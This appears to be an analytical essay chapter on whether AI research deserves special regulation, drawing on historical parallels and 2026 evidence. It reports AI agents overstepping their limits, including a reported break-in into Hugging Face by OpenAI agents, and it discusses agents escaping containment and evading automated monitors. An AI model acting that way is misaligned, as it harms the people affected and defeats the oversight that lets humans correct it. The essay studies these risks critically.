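Private ownership changes which laws a government needs for AI research, but it concerns who does the research. Six other arguments for the claim that AI research is a special case concern what the researchers are making. Most of them start from a real difference between AI and earlier science. Such a difference supports the claim only if it changes what researchers owe to others or makes a familiar means of restraint fail.

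### Harm that no user chooses

An atomic bomb does nothing until someone orders an attack, but an AI agent can cause harm that no user wanted. As the Korean journalist Cho points out, nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Critics conclude that AI developers cannot shift the blame to users the way physicists could.

That conclusion is right, but it applied to biologists first, because an organism can escape and, as Sinsheimer warned, multiply until it can't be recalled. In 1952 a French physician, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits with the myxoma virus to clear his walled estate. By the end of 1954 the disease had killed about 90 percent of the wild rabbits in France and was spreading through western Europe. The disease could spread without anyone else choosing to spread it, and a court fined Armand-Delille.

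There is also a precedent, from long before anyone built AI agents, for holding a researcher responsible for what a program did by itself. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him, and in 1991 an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to damage them.

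The more important difference is that an agent can change its methods. Morris's program had a few fixed ways of entering a computer, whereas an agent that fails at one approach can try another. AI developers cannot easily weaken an agent as biologists weakened their bacteria, because the abilities it would use to escape, such as writing code and getting around obstacles, are the same ones that make it useful. They have to test their containment against each new model, and an earlier model's failure to escape is little evidence that a more capable one would also fail.

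Developers can hardly say they could not have foreseen such harm. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* quoted a warning from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, that agents might drain bank accounts or impersonate people without their consent. Someone who trains a system to find its own methods should expect it to find some unwanted ones, even if they don't know which.

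### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, whereas a nuclear chain reaction did not help physicists do physics faster. If each model speeds up work on its successor, AI could advance too quickly for the people trying to make it safe or regulate it to keep up. Some conclude that society must restrain the research before its harms are clear.

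The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, because outsiders made it using internal data. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR put the real speed-up at about two times, though Infobae reports that it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

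Employees had said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had not thought about them carefully and a whole company speeds up less than each person's own tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also cautions that the index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and that models may be improving more slowly at messier work.

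Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

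A simple formula shows how these figures fit together. Suppose AI did a share f of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed. Research would then go

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. If the 26 percent that Claude led were a share of working time, this would give a speed-up of only about 1.35. To double the pace, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead. The formula also explains why very large gains on some tasks can produce a modest gain overall, since the slowest remaining step sets the pace.

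In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI had written more than 75 percent of the working code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human editing. The article also reports that the company's own index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, a difference that was not statistically significant. The monthly rate was still 30 percent higher, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so Google's data are compatible with a modest speed-up as well as with none.

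Six weeks later, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster progress to AI that helps develop new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He spoke after Google had released newer models, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, reports uneven gains. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of attempts to launch one.

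The acceleration at Anthropic is well supported, while the evidence from its rivals is less clear. What it means for control depends on a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In Edwardian Britain, for example, a royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the later problems became obvious, people had built their towns and jobs around driving. The AI researchers who said in 1972 that it was too early to act had noticed the first half of this problem, but not that waiting makes change harder.

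Faster research shortens the time between the two stages. Biologists and officials took 16 months to get from Asilomar to the NIH guidelines. If research goes twice as fast, 16 months bring as much progress as 32 did before. Across METR's range of speedups, they would bring as much as about 21 to 48 months did.

This does not mean that society should stop the research early. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, so he recommended decisions that people could easily reverse. In AI, that is a reason to delay releasing a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterward, and to keep enough skilled staff to run a hospital or a power grid without the model. It is also a reason to write rules that take effect when a model reaches a measured level of ability, since a fixed date will arrive too late if progress is faster than expected.

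AI could speed up safety research too. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for all its AI research, but about 12 percent of the computing power for the research that AI carried out. Dario Amodei has warned against relying too heavily on AI for safety research, because the models may not be trustworthy.

### One system for almost every purpose

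A frontier model has more uses than highly enriched uranium, which has few, or an engineered bacterium, which usually makes one product. It can help a student with chemistry and, unless something prevents it, a poisoner with the same chemistry. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls AI a general-purpose technology for science. He hopes it will make research faster and cheaper, but warns that it could also concentrate scientific power and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. The argument for treating AI as a special case is that nobody can block only the harmful uses of such a system, so society must either restrict all of it or accept everything people do with it.

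Cybersecurity is the clearest example of the difficulty. Repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require finding it first. Google trained Gemini 4 Argon to find and repair flaws. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google planned to release the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, but only to its own teams and defenders it trusted. Google was choosing among users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because attackers and defenders would use the same ability.

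Chemists and diplomats solved a similar problem by looking at purpose. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, including chlorine, as a weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. An inspector who finds far more of a chemical than a factory needs therefore has reason to ask questions.

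Advice from a model leaves no stockpile to inspect, but a company can monitor a model that it runs itself. Nautilus describes a September 2026 report from Anthropic on how the company had identified and disrupted attempts by foreign military laboratories to develop biological weapons with Claude. These were only the attempts that Anthropic noticed, but they show that monitoring can stop some people.

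Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer observe the model's users, but it can limit what the model learns before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of a fairly small language model. The model kept its general abilities and was hard to retrain on the dangerous subject, though it could still use such information if someone supplied it. Filtering training data works better for a narrow subject such as pathogens than for finding software flaws, which any good programmer can learn to do.

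Many harmful uses also require something besides the model. A person with a design for a virus needs DNA, and companies that make DNA can check what customers order. A model's generality makes it much harder to restrain misuse at a single point, especially after the weights are public, but society can still restrict some harmful uses without restricting everything.

### Odds of catastrophe and the burning of the air

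In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who is also quoted in Nautilus, put the chance that everyone would die as a result of superintelligence at about 50 percent, mostly because of actions in the next few to ten years. People who think AI is a special case argue that no earlier scientists kept working while giving such odds, and that the public should not let AI researchers do so.

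The nearest parallel is a fear from early in the atomic bomb project. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could then heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

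The fire could spread only if fusion supplied energy to the hot air faster than the air lost it. The physicists therefore compared the rate of energy gain from fusion with the rate of loss through radiation. Where they did not know a quantity, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they used a value that probably overstated the chance of ignition. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and few experiments supported it.

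Arthur Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability, because the physicists had found that ignition was impossible. If Compton's limit is reasonable, the risk Hubinger estimates is more than 30,000 times too high.

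But the physicists made a calculation, while Hubinger and Irving made judgments. A calculation starts from stated quantities and uses repeatable steps, so a critic can point to a wrong number and work out how much it matters. Hubinger and Irving combined many considerations, such as how capable models will become and how carefully companies will behave, and there is no accepted theory for weighing them. Two experts with similar evidence can therefore differ by a factor of five without either making an identifiable mistake. Irving did not expect his estimate to fall below 10 percent or rise above 90 percent before people learned the outcome.

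The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Neither method works for human extinction by AI, because it has never happened and no theory gives its probability. They concluded that governments should not treat a researcher's guess as a measurement.

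Some researchers have tried to calculate part of the risk. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how well weaker language models could supervise stronger ones in four games. Max Tegmark, a co-author, named the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system the "Compton constant" and urged companies to calculate it. The paper's model gives a probability above 90 percent for one way of supervising such a system. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the estimate assumes that results from games such as Mafia, in which players try to identify a liar, also apply to a superintelligent system.

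Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The lack of a calculation counts against confident predictions of disaster, but it is not a reason to feel safe. The physicists had specific grounds for ruling out the catastrophe before they tested the bomb, and AI researchers have no comparable grounds. They could not meet a general demand to prove AI safe, because nobody can list every way it might cause harm, but they can show narrower things, such as that a particular model cannot defeat the monitoring around it.

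The high odds bear more directly on responsibility. Hubinger believes his number, whether or not it is accurate, so the ordinary duty not to be reckless requires him to justify the risk. The physicists who tested the bomb, by contrast, thought they had ruled the danger out.

### Systems that may matter morally

AI research raises the question of whether the thing being built could suffer, which never arose with bombs. If an AI system could suffer, its developers might owe something to it as well as to the people it affects. Because of this possibility, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

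Metzinger thinks a system must meet four conditions to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that feel bad, and be unable to recognize those states as mere representations, so that it experiences them as its own. Scientists do not know which machines, if any, could meet these conditions. But developers can copy software as often as they like, so one mistake could create an enormous amount of suffering. Metzinger argues that people who create conscious beings are responsible for their suffering, so not knowing whether a machine could suffer is a reason to wait before building it.

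Scientists have long had duties to some of the beings they study. In 1876 the British Parliament required people who experimented on live vertebrates to hold a license and usually to use anesthetics. In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch recommended replacing animals where possible, using fewer of them, and refining experiments to cause less pain, and these principles now shape the law in many countries. Britain extended its protection to the common octopus in 1993, although an octopus's nervous system is very unlike a human one and there was no complete theory of consciousness.

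The parallel with animals supports Metzinger's view that researchers could owe something to what they make, but evidence of feeling is easier to interpret in animals than in language models. An injured octopus may tend its wound and avoid the place where it was hurt. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of pain, so a model could produce such a description whether or not it felt anything. Developers can also train a model to deny feelings, so its denials are no more reliable than its descriptions of pain.

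A moratorium would also be harder to apply than Paul Berg's, because researchers disagree about what might make a machine conscious. Under a rule against "knowingly" risking consciousness, a researcher who thinks computers can never be conscious could continue, while a colleague who takes the danger seriously would have to stop. Scientists would need to agree on a list of warning signs, which would first require agreement on at least some of the theory.

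Some developers worry more about AI seeming conscious than about it being conscious. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in September 2026 that Anthropic was unwise to develop models that imitate human consciousness, according to the Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. A limit on imitation would be easier to check than a limit on consciousness, and it could keep users from being misled. But it would not protect a system that did suffer, and it might make the suffering harder to notice.

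Animal research suggests a more practical precaution than a general halt. Researchers could look for evidence of suffering and, when another method works as well, avoid causing states that might be unpleasant. Such measures restrict research much less than a 25-year ban, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them.

### Whether people still control the research

Bernal and Polanyi debated which people should direct research. If AI systems come to direct research, there is also the question of whether people control it at all.

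On November 25, 2026, Axios reported a dispute about handing power to AI. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed that humanity would and should safely hand over some authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written three days earlier that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that curing cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if people had to give up control of their future in return.

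Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that supporters of autocracy have always said it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI."

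Dario Amodei distinguished governing people from performing tasks. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he thinks AI can increasingly drive cars, design drugs and write software by itself, while political decisions remain with democratic institutions. He also said that other companies talk about human agency but sell much the same automation.

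The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites earlier remarks that seem to conflict with this. In February Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. This fits his distinction if he meant something like braking a car, but not if he meant deciding whether to go to war. In 2024 he also predicted that AI systems would order humans around, but that doesn't mean he was recommending it.

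AI research is hard to place on either side of Amodei's line. Training a model is a task, but whoever decides how to train it also influences what it will later do for millions of people. Amodei seems to recognize this. He accepts that society may want limits on AI that improves itself, and he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He would divide decisions about AI's autonomy among governments, society, companies and individuals, depending on the use.

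Control could also pass to AI gradually, without anyone deciding to hand it over. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Each week, a second system picked out roughly 100,000 records of agent activity for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reached a person. Because most of this supervision is already automatic, people's control over the agents depends on how well the monitors detect serious problems. The supervision may be enough if the monitors are reliable. Joe Benton, who recently left Anthropic, told Reuters that there was no way to oversee models at the scale companies were training them.

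Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum had already warned about relying on machines that people do not understand, so the second question is not new, but it has become practical. Earlier debates took for granted that a funding agency, a city or a company could tell researchers to stop and expect them to understand and obey. If AI agents do most of the research, such an order is effective only if the agents follow it and someone can check that they have.

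### The case for AI as normal technology

Some people who take powerful AI seriously still criticize the arguments for treating it as a special case. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) defended debate about machines far more intelligent than humans as legitimate, but concluded that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology. Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for this position in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject the idea that people should think of AI as a new species, a view Tegmark had expressed to TIME a month earlier.

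"AI as Normal Technology" groups AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Its central argument is that after a method is invented, someone still has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organizations have to change how they work. There is a limit to how fast each of these stages can go. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been. Productivity rose substantially only decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and trained workers to use them.

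Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the tool missed about two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, so a better model in a laboratory does not immediately change medicine. On this view, if research at Anthropic doubled in speed, society would have more time than it appears to, because adoption would still take years.

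Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A capable system needs access to money, machines or other computers to cause great harm, and people can limit that access. Engineers already give programs only the permissions they need, monitor them and add ways to shut them down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

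For misuse, they favor defenses outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot always tell whether the request comes from a salesperson or a thief. Email filters and web browsers have more information about where the message came from and where its links lead. In their view, society should therefore become more resilient, for example by improving these defenses, rather than rely on restricting powerful models to a few companies. With such concentration, a failure or abuse at a single company could also affect everyone.

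In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stressed that a normal technology could still have unpredictable and harmful effects. They also told readers not to treat the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 as proof of their thesis, which concerned adoption over decades and did not depend on any one model.

Two months later they published a list of points of agreement with the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. The groups agreed that if, within the decade, companies built and deployed AI able to do essentially everything humans can, the world would not remain normal. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration inside a company.

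Beyond this agreement, the two groups differ largely over facts, such as how soon AI could replace researchers and how quickly people would adopt it. The 2026 evidence is relevant to both questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is still persuasive for hospitals and factories, but it does not describe AI companies well. Much of Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released. A company can use a new model for research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries, and the model can affect outsiders if it escapes or someone steals it. Normal delays in adoption therefore protect society least inside AI companies, where the most capable models are used first.

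Some of their argument applies inside the companies too. OpenAI's agents monitor training runs much better than they launch them, and people remain central to its research, so human work can still limit its pace. Their recommended controls, such as narrow permissions and independent monitoring, are sensible whether or not AI is exceptional. The disagreement matters most for measures that would be wasteful if their argument is right, such as a long halt to training or a licensing system that only a few companies could satisfy.

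### Who gains if AI is exceptional

If AI is so unusual that only its builders understand it, governments may rely on them to describe the danger, write the rules and decide who is safe enough to continue. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, raised a version of this concern when he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written for its own benefit. Warnings may also serve as advertising, because saying that a product could destroy the world implies that it is powerful.

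Albergotti thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were concerned, but argued that the company did harm because of its reputation for caution. He said that if people who fear AI are willing to build it, building it seems acceptable for anyone.

Before AI, other experts gained authority from dangers they had created. Physicists became important government advisers after Hiroshima, and critics of Asilomar complained that biologists had made themselves the judges of their own research. These experts understood the dangers better than most people, but they also had a stake in which solutions seemed reasonable.

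A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this shows that the special-case arguments are false. But it does give outsiders a reason to examine what each company asks for. Anthropic supported California's law on frontier models, which places its heaviest duties on large developers, so its support is hard to explain as an attempt to keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposals to hold back Chinese developers fit the objection better, because they would help Anthropic against its rivals.

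The builders' greatest advantage is information. Governments that want to decide for themselves whether AI research is accelerating need the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A public agency could read the full version without publishing it.
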